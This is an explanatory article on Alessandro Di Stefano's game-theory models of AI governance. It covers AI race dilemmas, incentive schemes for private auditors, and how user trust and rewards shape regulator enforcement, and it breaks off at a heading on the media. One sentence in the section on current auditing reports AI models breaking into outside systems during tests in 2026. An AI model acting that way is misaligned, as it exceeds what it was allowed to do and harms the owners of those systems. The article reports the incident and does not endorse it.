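# Alessandro Di Stefano's evolutionary game theory models of AI governance

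## Di Stefano's path from network science to models of AI races

Alessandro Di Stefano is a computer scientist at Teesside University in England. With Paolo Bova, The Anh Han and other co-authors, he builds mathematical models of how AI companies, auditors, regulators, users and journalists respond to one another's incentives. Most of these models belong to evolutionary game theory, the study of games in which players copy more successful strategies instead of calculating the best move. The field began in biology, where John Maynard Smith and George Price formalised contests between animals in 1973, and economists, physicists and computer scientists later took it up (Han, 2023, *Evolutionary game theory*). The approach appeals to AI governance researchers because data on races between AI developers are scarce, and a model can at least show which assumptions lead to which outcomes.

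Di Stefano came to the subject from engineering. He is from Catania, Sicily, and took two degrees in telecommunications engineering at the city's university, followed by a doctorate in systems engineering. He finished the doctorate in 2015 with a thesis on how social behaviours evolve on multilayer networks. According to Teesside University's *Personal profile*, he then spent almost four years as a postdoctoral researcher in Catania and held research posts at King's College London under Nishanth Sastry and at Cambridge under Pietro Liò, with whom he has worked since 2012. He is now an associate professor at Teesside and supervises Bova's doctorate.

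Di Stefano has apparently given no interviews about AI governance. The press coverage on his Teesside page concerns peatland restoration and flat roofing, and the invited talk he lists for October 2022 was a general one on AI, game theory and complex networks. On his website, he describes governance as one part of a wider programme that combines those three subjects and aims to keep AI systems safe and fair when many of them interact. His more specific views on policy appear only in joint papers, so readers cannot distinguish them from his co-authors' views.

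### Cooperation on multiplex networks

In his early work, Di Stefano studied why people cooperate when they could gain more by cheating. The standard version of this problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator bears a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, while a defector bears no cost and gives nothing. Two cooperators each earn b − c and two defectors each earn 0, but a defector who meets a cooperator earns b and leaves the cooperator with −c. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and people copy those who earn more, defection takes over.

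Networks can change this result, because cooperators who are neighbours help one another. In *Quantifying the Role of Homophily in Human Cooperation*, Di Stefano, Scatà and colleagues (2015) studied how homophily, the tendency to link with similar people, affects cooperation in a multiplex network. In such a network, the same people have links in several layers, such as family, colleagues and friends, and a different set of neighbours in each.

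Their simulation had 1,000 people in three layers. Each layer was scale-free, meaning a few hubs had very many links and most people had few. They picked a "critical mass" of people, central in the network and similar to those around them, to start cooperation. At each step the program drew a person at random and added up that person's earnings from games with all neighbours in one layer, then did the same for a neighbour in another layer. The first person copied the second with a probability that depended on the gap in earnings, how alike the two were, and how many contacts in the other layer already behaved as the first person did.

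The simulations settled within 200 rounds. Cooperation spread faster and formed larger groups with high homophily (a standard deviation of 1 in the values that set how people differ) than with low homophily (a standard deviation of 8), where defection lingered. Cooperation also spread faster when one layer had stronger ties to the other two (0.6, with 0.3 between those two) than when all ties between layers had a strength of 0.4.

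Part of this result follows from the set-up. Similarity enters the copying rule directly, and the study used scale-free networks because earlier work had found that they favour cooperation. A companion study, *Combining evolutionary game theory and network theory to analyze human cooperation patterns* (Scatà, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2016), added the Snowdrift game, in which cooperating is still the better response to a defector, just as a driver stuck in snow does better to dig alone than to stay stuck. Homophily again sped up cooperation, but the position of the first cooperators in the network partly offset its effect.

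Experiments with people give the simulations mixed support. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a test with 1,229 participants, some in a square lattice and some in a scale-free network. Cooperation reached the same level in both, about the same as in populations with no network. By contrast, *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* reports high and stable cooperation when the ratio b/c exceeded the average number of neighbours, and declining cooperation when it did not.

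Participants in the lattice experiment responded to what their neighbours had done and ignored their neighbours' earnings. In Di Stefano's later models of AI companies, players instead copy whoever earns more. This assumption is easier to accept for companies, which probably watch one another's profits more closely than volunteers in an experiment do, but neither experiment tested it on companies.

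Two later papers moved from individuals towards firms and institutions. On his website, Di Stefano lists "Shake on It", a July 2022 conference paper about commitments and coordination in networks of technology firms. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020), an earlier paper he did not co-write, describes a similar game in which firms do best collectively when they adopt a mixture of technologies (with two firms, a different one each), and prior commitments help them reach that mixture.

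The other paper, *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness* (Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2022), added an outside investor who spends money to encourage fair offers in the Ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The investor sees only part of the population. In networks where some people have many more links than others, the investor needed less information and could relax a strict and costly scheme of intervention. Targeting influential people cut spending further, provided the investor accepted a lower minimum standard of fairness. A regulator with limited staff and limited information about the companies it oversees has a similar problem.

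### How the models work

Di Stefano's governance papers build on a model of the AI race that Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts developed without him. They first presented it in *To regulate or not*, which they released as a preprint in 2019 and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2020. Much of the later work uses the same method.

It starts from a table of payoffs: what each strategy earns against every other. In a population of Z companies, a company's success is its average payoff over all the others it might meet. From time to time a company compares itself with another. If it earns f and the other earns g, it copies the other's strategy with probability

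1 / (1 + exp[−β(g − f)]).

This is the Fermi function, and β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. At β = 0, a company has a 50% chance of copying a rival regardless of their payoffs. At β = 0.1, the value in most of the race paper's examples, it has a 73% chance of copying a rival that earns 10 more.

Companies also occasionally try a strategy at random, which modellers call mutation. Han and his co-authors assume mutation is so rare that a new strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before another appears, so at most two strategies compete at once. The chance that a new strategy spreads from one company to all of them is its fixation probability. It depends on the ratio between the chance of losing an adopter and the chance of gaining one, calculated for each number of adopters from 1 to Z − 1. With the Fermi function, this ratio is exp(−β × the new strategy's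 payoff advantage). The fixation probability is the reciprocal of 1 plus the sum of the running products of these ratios. If the two strategies earn the same, every ratio is 1 and the fixation probability is 1/Z, or 1% among 100 companies.

The fixation probabilities show how often the population moves from one uniform state to another. They determine the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run. If safe newcomers take over an unsafe population 3% of the time, and unsafe newcomers take over a safe one 1% of the time, the population is safe three quarters of the time.

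Real cases are seldom so balanced, because the method magnifies small differences. Suppose one strategy always earns 1 more than the other, with β = 0.1 and 100 companies. The better strategy's fixation probability rises from 1% to about 9.5%, while the other's falls to about 5 in a million, and the population spends more than 99.99% of its time with the better strategy. This magnification is a large part of the reason the published charts have sharp borders.

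Modellers can locate the borders without simulation by checking which strategy is risk-dominant, meaning that it does better than its rival against an opponent equally likely to play either. In a large population, imitation tends to select the risk-dominant strategy. For very large populations, modellers can also use replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy's share x grows at the rate x × (its payoff − the average payoff). These equations leave out chance, so where the population ends up can depend on where it starts.

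### The AI race and the dilemma zone

In the race model, two developers compete to achieve supremacy in some area of AI, which takes W rounds of work at normal speed. They share a market benefit b in every round, and whoever finishes first takes a prize B. A safe developer pays a cost c per round and works at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and works at speed s, greater than 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. However, it risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and if its unsafe behavior is discovered, it loses the benefit for that round. A third type of developer starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move.

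The outcome depends on the length of the race. With b = 4, B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, much more than the market benefit. For such short races, one can ignore b and c. The payoffs per round are then as follows, in units of half the prize spread over W rounds:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 2s(1 − risk) | s(1 − risk) |

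Two safe developers tie and split the prize. An unsafe developer beats a safe one, but gets the prize only if no disaster happens. The 2 appears because the unsafe winner takes the whole prize instead of half, and the s because it wins in fewer rounds.

Society, which in this model means the developers' average payoff, does better with universal safety if 1 > s(1 − risk). Rearranged, that is

risk > 1 − 1/s.

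Safety is risk-dominant if the top row of the table adds up to more than the bottom row: 1 + 0 > 3s(1 − risk), or

risk > 1 − 1/(3s).

The second threshold is always higher. The dilemma zone is the range between the two, where society prefers safe development but companies settle on unsafe development. At s = 1.5, it covers risks from 0.33 to 0.78. Companies develop unsafely at lower risks, which raises the average payoff, and develop safely without any regulation at higher risks. The auditing papers that Di Stefano later co-wrote use p = 1 − risk, the probability that no disaster happens, which reverses both inequalities. Society then prefers safety when p < 1/s, imitation selects safety when p < 1/(3s), and the dilemma zone at s = 1.5 covers values of p from 0.22 to 0.67.

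The table also shows that the zone contains two different problems. When s = 1.5 and the risk is 0.6, everyone earns 1 if all are safe and 0.6 if all are unsafe, but an unsafe developer earns 1.2 against a safe one, so this is the Prisoner's Dilemma again. At a risk of 0.7, an unsafe developer earns only 0.9 against a safe rival, so it would do better to be safe too. Companies still end up unsafe, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. The problem changes at a risk of 1 − 1/(2s), which is about 0.67 here. Above that point, a temporary rule might in principle be enough, since companies that had all become safe would have little reason to go back. Below it, they would always have a reason to cut corners.

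Developers who copy their rival's last move do not shift these borders in a short race, but additional competitors do. Han and colleagues found that with more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows upwards until the region of voluntary safety disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one team will cut corners and win.

In long races, with W = 1,000,000, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers earn mostly from the market benefit. Safe strategies then do well, because being found out or causing a disaster threatens that steady income. But two safe developers each earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 per round, while two unsafe ones each earn 2 × (1 − risk) if nobody checks them, which is more as long as the risk is below 0.5. The conflict can therefore be reversed, with companies more cautious than is best for the common good as the model defines it. These papers use "overregulation"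 to mean slowing companies down when society would, by that measure, gain from their taking the risk.

That measure of welfare is the weakest part of the model as a guide to policy. In these payoffs, a disaster can at most cancel what the unsafe developer has earned. Han and colleagues checked what happens when other developers share the setback, and the borders for short races did not move. Harm to people outside the race would move them a long way. If a disaster also did the public harm worth ten times half the prize for each developer, the threshold at which society prefers safety would fall, at s = 1.5, from 0.33 to 0.03. Nearly all of the region where, according to the model, companies should be left alone would then become part of the dilemma zone.

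Han concedes that regulators need estimates of risk and of the gain from speed, and that data for these are usually missing early in a technology's development. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, Han, Santos and colleagues argue that this makes incentives harder to design than in an ordinary cooperation problem. More cooperation is always desirable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas a fine for unsafe development can help or hurt depending on the risk.

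The same four researchers proposed a way round the problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). Developers in their model chose whether to pledge safety before the race, and the scheme punished only those who pledged and then cheated. A developer who refused to pledge could take risks freely, but those willing to pledge then stopped taking precautions when racing against it, so refusing brought no easy win over a safe rival. In simulations with two developers, this kept risk-taking where the risk was low and reduced it in the dilemma zone, without anyone having to measure the risk first. The scheme does need someone able to detect and punish broken pledges. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived.

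Di Stefano is not an author of any of these race papers, nor of the 2021 study of rewards and sanctions by the same four researchers. He joined this line of work in 2023, with a conference paper on regulatory markets and the first version of the auditing study. In March 2025 he was one of 18 researchers at a workshop on modelling AI governance. He co-wrote all three papers on trust and the media that Teesside University lists from the workshop. The race model treats the chance that somebody discovers unsafe development as a fixed number, while the auditing study examines what it would take to pay private auditors to look for it.

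## How to pay auditors so that AI companies develop safely

Governments lack people who can check the newest AI systems, because much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies that build them. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets as a way round this. The government sets the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and licenses private regulators, and each company must hire one of them. The latest version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), presents it as an answer to two problems. Legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, and the technical standards that industry can write involve choices about values that people accountable to the public should make.

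Private regulators who compete for clients may also compete to be lenient, or may stop looking hard. Credit rating agencies failed in this way before the financial crisis of 2007–8. In the preprint *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) therefore asked how a government should pay private regulators so that they invest in good checks. A three-page version, *A tale of two Regulatory Markets* (2023), followed that July at ALIFE, an artificial life conference in Sapporo. In the journal version, *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) called the private regulators "auditors". Bova conceived the model, wrote the software and drafted the paper, while Di Stefano and Han supervised and edited.

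### The auditing game

An auditor first decides whether to be good or bad at its job. A good auditor pays for specialists and tools, and in the main example it detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time, while a bad auditor never detects any. After fees from clients, a good auditor loses 1 and a bad one breaks even, so without public money every auditor chooses to be bad. The government cannot tell the two apart in advance, and paying both the same amount would still leave the bad auditor 1 better off.

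AI companies see what their auditor has chosen and then race each other, as in the model by Han and colleagues. They can choose to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when their auditor is good. A company caught being unsafe must slow down to half the speed of a safe one. It then has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival and no longer risks a disaster.

Bova et al. illustrate the game with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6, which lies in the dilemma zone. The companies' payoffs per round are as follows, in units of half the prize spread over the race, and leaving out the small cost of safety:

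| | No detection, safe rival | No detection, unsafe rival | Detection rate 0.6, safe rival | Detection rate 0.6, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe company | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Unsafe company | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The 0.88 has two parts. An unsafe company escapes detection 40% of the time and then earns 1.2 on average, which contributes 0.48. The other 60% of the time, it is caught and has a one-in-three chance of winning the whole prize, worth 2, which contributes 0.40. A safe company now earns 0.80 against an unsafe rival because the auditor catches that rival 60% of the time, and the safe company then wins the prize two times in three.

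Without detection, the unsafe row adds up to 1.8 and the safe row to 1, so unsafe development is risk-dominant. With a good auditor, the safe row adds up to 1.8 and the unsafe row to 1.38, and safety becomes risk-dominant. It even pays better against either kind of rival. (The published table omits the speed advantage from the unsafe company's payoff against a safe rival. Taken as printed, it would give the unsafe row 1.22, and safety would still win.)

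A company therefore does best to develop safely under a good auditor and unsafely under a bad one. This makes good auditors valuable to society, but it also means they rarely catch a company developing unsafely.

### Bounty Incentives and Vigilant Incentives

Bova et al. compare two ways for a government to pay. Under Bounty Incentives, which the journal version renames "Adversarial Incentives", an auditor receives a payment g only for catching an unsafe company. Under Vigilant Incentives, every auditor receives g, and the government takes it back from those found to have missed unsafe behaviour. With g = 1.2, auditors earn:

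| Companies' strategy | Good auditor, Bounty | Bad auditor, Bounty | Good auditor, Vigilant | Bad auditor, Vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why Bounty Incentives fail. A good auditor deters its clients from cutting corners, so it finds nothing to report and loses the 1 it spent on quality. A bad auditor's clients are unsafe, but it doesn't notice, so it earns 0. Good auditors therefore copy bad ones, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

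A larger bounty cannot fix this, because a good auditor whose clients are all safe collects no bounties. If bad auditors sometimes caught an unsafe company by luck, a larger bounty would make things worse, since only they would have unsafe clients to catch. If companies were always unsafe, a bounty above 1.67 would make good auditing profitable (0.6 × 1.67 = 1). But those companies would then earn more by becoming safe, and good auditors would again collect no bounties.

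This argument assumes that companies know how good their auditor is. If they could not tell, some would develop unsafely in the hope that their auditor was bad. Good auditors would catch some of these companies, and a large enough bounty could sustain some good auditing. The assumption is plausible when a company works closely with its auditor for months, but less plausible for surprise inspections.

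Vigilant Incentives pay for deterrence itself. Against companies that are safe only under a good auditor, the good auditor keeps its payment and earns g − 1. The bad auditor lets unsafe companies through and loses the payment, so it earns 0. Good auditing pays if g − 1 > 0, that is, if g is greater than 1. More generally, the payment has to exceed

(extra cost of quality) / (1 − bad auditor's detection rate²).

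When both companies in a race are unsafe, an auditor must catch both to keep its payment, and the chance of that is the square of its detection rate. At g = 1.2, the scheme stops favouring good auditors once bad ones have a detection rate above about 0.41.

Even then, some auditors remain bad. When all companies are safe, a company that would cut corners under a bad auditor looks the same as one that never would. If companies that never cut corners happen to spread, a bad auditor earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, so auditors become complacent and unsafe development can return. The market can also get stuck when companies are always unsafe, because a good auditor then loses 0.57 and gives up. In the simulations, good auditors were common in the dilemma zone but never universal.

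Combining the two schemes also works poorly. The auditing market collapsed when the government paid 20% of its money as bounties, but survived at 10%. The condition on g explains both results. The Vigilant part of the payment is 0.96 at 20%, just below the cost of quality, and 1.08 at 10%. The mixture seems to fail because the Vigilant part is too small, which a larger total budget could fix, and not because bounties are harmful in themselves.

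Bova et al. separately worry that paying auditors a bounty for each violation they report might lead them to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when real ones are rare. Hostility between auditors and companies could also alienate people inside the companies who care about safety. A reputation system that gives the best ratings to auditors who report the most violations would work like a bounty too. Ordinary bug bounties are different because software companies voluntarily pay outsiders who find security flaws, and nobody punishes the companies for those flaws.

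### How much checking is best

In this model, a high detection rate can lead to overregulation. Without an auditor, the dilemma zone at a speed advantage of 1.5 extends up to a risk of 0.78. A detection rate of 0.3 lowers this limit to about 0.66, and a rate of 0.6 lowers it to about 0.41. A rate of 0.65 brings it close to 0.33, the risk at which society begins to prefer safety. At a rate of 0.8, companies would develop safely even if cutting corners carried no risk. Bova et al. therefore put the best detection rate at around 0.6.

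That figure assumes that an unsafe company only slows down when it is caught. A lower detection rate would be enough if auditors could shut the company out of the race altogether, but Di Stefano and his co-authors think such bans are unrealistic against companies as powerful as Microsoft. They also admit that nobody knows what detection rate real auditors would reach. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a rate that is too low seems the more likely problem.

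The size of the payment, g, involves a similar trade-off. Averaged over speed advantages from 1 to 5 and all risk levels, welfare jumps once g passes 1 but falls again if g becomes too large. A very large payment makes good auditing profitable even where companies remain unsafe, which leads to overregulation. Under the published payoffs, this starts at g = 2.8, although the paper's appendix describes it as already happening at g = 2.

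How much overregulation matters depends on the disaster risk and speed advantage of real AI development. As an illustration, Bova et al. suppose that large language models have a disaster risk of around 50% and a speed advantage of around 4. At that speed, the dilemma zone covers only disaster risks from 75% to 92%, so auditing would mostly slow down development that is worth the risk in the model.

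The example uses the race model's measure of welfare, which leaves out harm to the public. When the model includes harm to outsiders equal to 20% of society's benefit from having the technology early, auditing does much more good and overregulation "ceases to be an important concern". This justifies larger payments and higher detection rates. The case for auditing is also stronger if a disaster hurts every AI company, or if faster development is itself riskier.

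The scheme works less well when there are few AI companies. The main simulations have 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. With about 10 AI companies, chance has more influence on which strategy spreads, and good auditors become rarer in the dilemma zone and more common where the risk is low. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 changes nothing, but the model doesn't include competition between auditors, so this result is weak evidence about a market dominated by a few large auditing firms.

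### Private auditors or a public regulator

Bova et al. also compare their auditing market with a government regulator that has the same detection rate of 0.6. The regulator is better at preventing unsafe development because it never becomes complacent, and every company in the dilemma zone becomes safe. But it also keeps catching and slowing companies where the risk is low, and Bova et al. find a "massive loss in welfare" there. With a speed advantage of 4 and a risk of 0.5, for example, unsafe companies earn 2 each if nobody checks them and about 1.4 under constant checks. Private auditors give up in such a market because they cannot deter any company and keep losing their payments. Bova et al. consider this a useful failsafe, since a government may not know whether it is in the dilemma zone.

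The comparison assumes that a public regulator never relaxes its oversight. Real agencies change their priorities and inspect some firms more often than others. A public agency could also follow the model's rule for private auditors and withdraw from markets where its checks do not change behaviour.

That rule is questionable. Auditors leave wherever deterrence fails, which helps only if deterrence fails where the risk is low. At a detection rate of 0.6, this is roughly the case. But at a detection rate of 0.3 and a speed advantage of 1.5, companies stay unsafe at risks up to 0.66, so private auditors would leave a large part of the dilemma zone, where society needs them. The comparison also leaves out harm to outsiders. If that harm is large, overregulation matters little compared with the public regulator's better record on unsafe development.

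There are other arguments for public auditing. A government that can find what auditors missed already has much of the expertise it would need to do the audits itself. It can also claim a legitimacy that companies lack. Even the organisation Fathom, which favours a large role for private expertise, accepts in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that only government can supply democratic accountability. Nuclear power provides a precedent, since the resident inspectors at American plants work for the public regulator. The case for private auditors rests on pay, speed and variety of methods, none of which the model includes. Di Stefano and his co-authors call the two approaches "complements rather than substitutes".

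### Objections to the model

Imitation may be a poor description of how a handful of large AI laboratories behave. They employ strategists and lawyers who can work out the consequences of a rule before it takes effect. Bova et al. concede that large companies may be more forward-looking, but defend imitation as a first approximation, partly because it has close mathematical links with reinforcement learning.

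They have a better reply in their own paper, where they also solve the game by backward induction, the standard method for players who calculate. This means working out what companies will do under each kind of auditor, then letting the auditor choose. Bounties fail and Vigilant Incentives succeed under the same condition, g > 1. In the worked example, a calculating company would also make the same choices as an imitating one, because safety earns more against any rival under a good auditor and less against any rival under a bad one. The objection is stronger against the results about how often auditors become complacent and the comparison with government, because both come from the imitation process.

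A more serious difficulty is that the model assumes the government always discovers what auditors missed. If it discovers only a fraction q of the misses, a bad auditor keeps its payment the rest of the time and earns g(1 − q), while a good one still earns g − 1. Good auditing then requires g > 1/q. If the government finds half of the misses, the payment must exceed 2, and a payment of 1.2 is enough only if the government finds more than 83% of them. Bova et al. call government monitoring "essential", but do not estimate how good it has to be.

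Di Stefano and his co-authors also do not model capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they check, or outright collusion. In the worked example, a good auditor earns only 0.2 more than a bad one, so a favour from a client worth slightly more than that would outweigh the incentive. They acknowledge that such rewards could outweigh government payments, and that captured auditing may be worse than none because it gives false reassurance. They argue that a company would find it harder to win over many private auditors than one public agency.

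This holds only if the auditors are independent of one another. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that test AI systems. He found overlapping staff, former employees of AI companies, and shared funding from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Shared funding does not prove that anyone's results are biased, but it means the twelve organisations may provide far fewer than twelve independent opinions.

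Finally, auditors may decline to take part. The model assumes that every auditor stays in the market, where a bad auditor earns the same as it would by staying out. Yet a good auditor with persistently unsafe clients loses money under Vigilant Incentives, even though it catches most of them. In the simulations, fining auditors whose clients cause a disaster would drive out bad auditors at all but the lowest risks, but Bova et al. warn that good auditors might leave too if they expected to be fined for unsafe clients they had honestly missed. They accept that governments may have to pay auditors for taking part as well as for quality, and leave a full comparison of costs and benefits to later work.

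### Who pays the auditors now

The largest current experiment with outside auditors uses neither payment scheme. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire the external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

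The companies themselves hire the auditors, so an auditor's income depends on the client it is judging. Bova et al. expected that companies free to set the price would pay more to auditors likely to judge them favourably, which would make bad auditing even more profitable relative to good auditing. They also noted that a company may pay extra for a respected auditor if that wins it customers, which would have the opposite effect. The accord includes no public payment to shift these incentives towards good auditing.

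It also states no consequence for an auditor that misses a problem. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the government has not committed to checking the auditor's work or withholding anything if that work proves wrong. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline. An auditor could still lose its reputation for missing a problem, but only if the failure became public. When AI models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents themselves. Under Vigilant Incentives, an auditor that had missed such an incident would be better off if its client did not disclose it.

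The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that they overlook pending job offers and cannot stop a company from using future access to its models as leverage. In the model's terms, this is the opposite of a bounty, because an evaluator that finds a problem may lose its next contract.

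Two features of the American market make the model's optimistic results harder to apply. Six companies signed the accord, fewer than the ten at which auditing had already lost some of its effect in the simulations. And the model requires every company to have an auditor, whereas the accord binds only its signatories. That could change. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. A mandate would settle who must have an auditor, but legislators would still have to decide whether the client or a public fund pays the fee, and who checks for what auditors miss.

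## Users, regulators and the media: what makes regulation work

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled users, who are absent from the auditing study, and asked when users' ability to refuse to adopt AI gives regulators a reason to do their job. Di Stefano is one of the eleven authors. Alalawi and colleagues (2025) published the journal version in *Applied Mathematics and Computation*.

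### Why regulators never enforce in the basic model

The model has separate populations of users, developers and regulators, and one member of each takes part in every game. The regulators may be private firms to which a government has delegated enforcement. Players imitate one another as in the earlier models, but only within their own population.

Alalawi and colleagues model a user, a developer and a regulator. The user adopts AI or refuses it. The developer builds either safe AI, which costs an extra 0.5, or unsafe AI. The regulator enforces the rules, at a cost, or does nothing. When the user adopts, the developer earns 4 from the sale. The regulator also earns 4, because Alalawi and colleagues assume that its funding grows with the use of AI, for example through a sales tax. A regulator that enforces the rules fines an unsafe developer 1.5 and spends 0.5 imposing the fine.

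Safe AI is worth 4 to the user, and unsafe AI is worth a fraction ε of that. The simulations use two values. At ε = 0.2, unsafe AI is still somewhat useful (0.8), while at ε = −0.1 it does harm (−0.4). With harmful unsafe AI and an enforcement cost of 0.5, the payoffs after a user adopts are:

| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
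| Safe | Does nothing | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does nothing | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user refuses, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer and an enforcing regulator still pay their costs of 0.5.

The regulator earns more by doing nothing in every case (4 instead of 3.5, 4 instead of 3, or 0 instead of −0.5). A heavier fine would reduce a fined developer's payoff of 2.5, but it wouldn't change the regulator's payoffs. Regulators therefore stop enforcing however large the fine is, and developers then save 0.5 by cutting corners. Users adopt the unsafe product if it is still useful to them and refuse it if it is harmful. The European Commission has been able to fine AI providers up to 3% of global turnover since August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, but in this model the power to fine deters developers only if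 the regulator gains from using it.

### Rewarding regulators who catch unsafe developers

The first remedy is a government reward for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches, much like Bounty Incentives in the auditing study. Suppose the reward is 2, which leaves 1.5 after the cost of imposing the fine, and all users adopt. Enforcing then changes a regulator's earnings by

1.5 × (share of unsafe developers) − 0.5,

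which is positive when more than a third of developers are unsafe. Complying changes a developer's earnings by

1.5 × (share of enforcing regulators) − 0.5,

which is positive when more than a third of regulators enforce.

These two conditions produce a cycle. Widespread unsafe development makes enforcement profitable, so regulators enforce and developers start to comply. Regulators then stop enforcing because there are too few offenders to catch, and unsafe development returns.

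The equations also show that, averaged over a full cycle in a very large population, two thirds of developers comply and one third of regulators enforce. Doubling the fine to 3 would leave average compliance unchanged but halve average enforcement to one sixth, because fewer inspections would be enough to deter developers. Doubling what the regulator keeps from each reward, to 3, would cut the average share of unsafe developers from a third to a sixth. In this model, then, paying the regulator more makes AI safer, while a larger fine mainly reduces the amount of enforcement needed.

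Rewarding regulators fails completely when unsafe AI harms users, because a regulator can collect a reward only if someone has adopted an unsafe product. Once users refuse to adopt, enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 and earns nothing. In the simulations of this case (ε = −0.1), adoption never became established.

For this harmful case, the preprint lists another possible resting point, in which all users adopt and all developers comply although no regulator enforces. It describes this state, apparently by mistake, as stable if the fine exceeds the cost of safety. A state is stable only if small deviations from it shrink, which requires all its eigenvalues (the rates at which those deviations grow) to be negative. Here the preprint's formula gives developers an eigenvalue of +0.5, equal to the cost of safety. With no regulator enforcing, a developer who cuts corners saves 0.5 and risks nothing,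 so others copy it. The preprint rules out the same state for this reason when unsafe AI is still useful, and the reason also applies here because the eigenvalue does not depend on how useful unsafe AI is.

### Conditional trust

The second remedy relies on users. Under conditional trust, a user adopts AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. The model assumes that this reputation is public and accurate. A regulator that does nothing loses its payoff of 4, because conditional users don't adopt AI.

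If all users trust conditionally and all developers comply, a regulator that enforces the rules gains 3.5, which is a benefit of 4 minus a cost of 0.5. Developers also have a reason to comply, since the fine of 1.5 exceeds the 0.5 they would save by breaking the rules. Safe development, adoption and enforcement then support one another without a government reward. In the simulations, this outcome prevailed at every level of reward, whether unsafe AI was useful or harmful.

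When enforcement costs 5, the same regulator loses 1 by enforcing (4 − 5 = −1). It can still profit if the reward for catching unsafe developers is large and there are enough of them to catch, but it loses this income as developers begin to comply, and the cycle returns. Conditional trust can even leave users worse off. If unsafe AI is worth 0.8 to users and no regulator enforces, those who trust unconditionally get 0.8 and those who trust conditionally get nothing.

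Enforcement also needs some users who are willing to adopt, because without them an enforcing regulator only loses its costs. When developers comply and enforcement costs 0.5, at least one user in eight must trust conditionally for the regulator to recover that cost (4 × 1/8 = 0.5). In a finite population, conditional users can become this common by chance. As long as no regulator enforces, they never adopt and earn 0, the same as users who always refuse, so their number can drift upwards.

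The weakest assumption is that regulators benefit when users adopt AI. Conditional trust works because users can withhold a payoff of 4 from a regulator that does nothing. A regulator with a fixed budget would receive the same payoff whether or not it enforced the rules, so users could not influence it by withholding adoption. The assumption suits private certifiers funded by fees better than it suits most public agencies. Regulators that benefit from adoption also have an interest in the growth of the industry they oversee, which could have side effects that the model leaves out.

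Users also need to know which regulators do good work. Alalawi and colleagues recommend a register of AI models, so that users can match each evaluation to the system it covers. They suggest that evaluators publish their test plans in advance, which would make it harder to hide a careless evaluation.

Alternatively, users could check developers themselves. Han and several other participants in the 2025 Teesside workshop later modelled users who deal with the same developer for ten rounds and can pay to see whether it behaved safely. If a user always checks and leaves after one unsafe round, a safe developer earns 35 (3.5 per round) and an unsafe one earns less than 4. Low-cost checks can therefore keep developers safe even when the official fine is smaller than the cost of safety. In simulations with such a small fine, a checking cost of 0.5 per round led to cycles of safe and unsafe development.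 At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, then developers became unsafe, and finally adoption collapsed.

### The media as investigators

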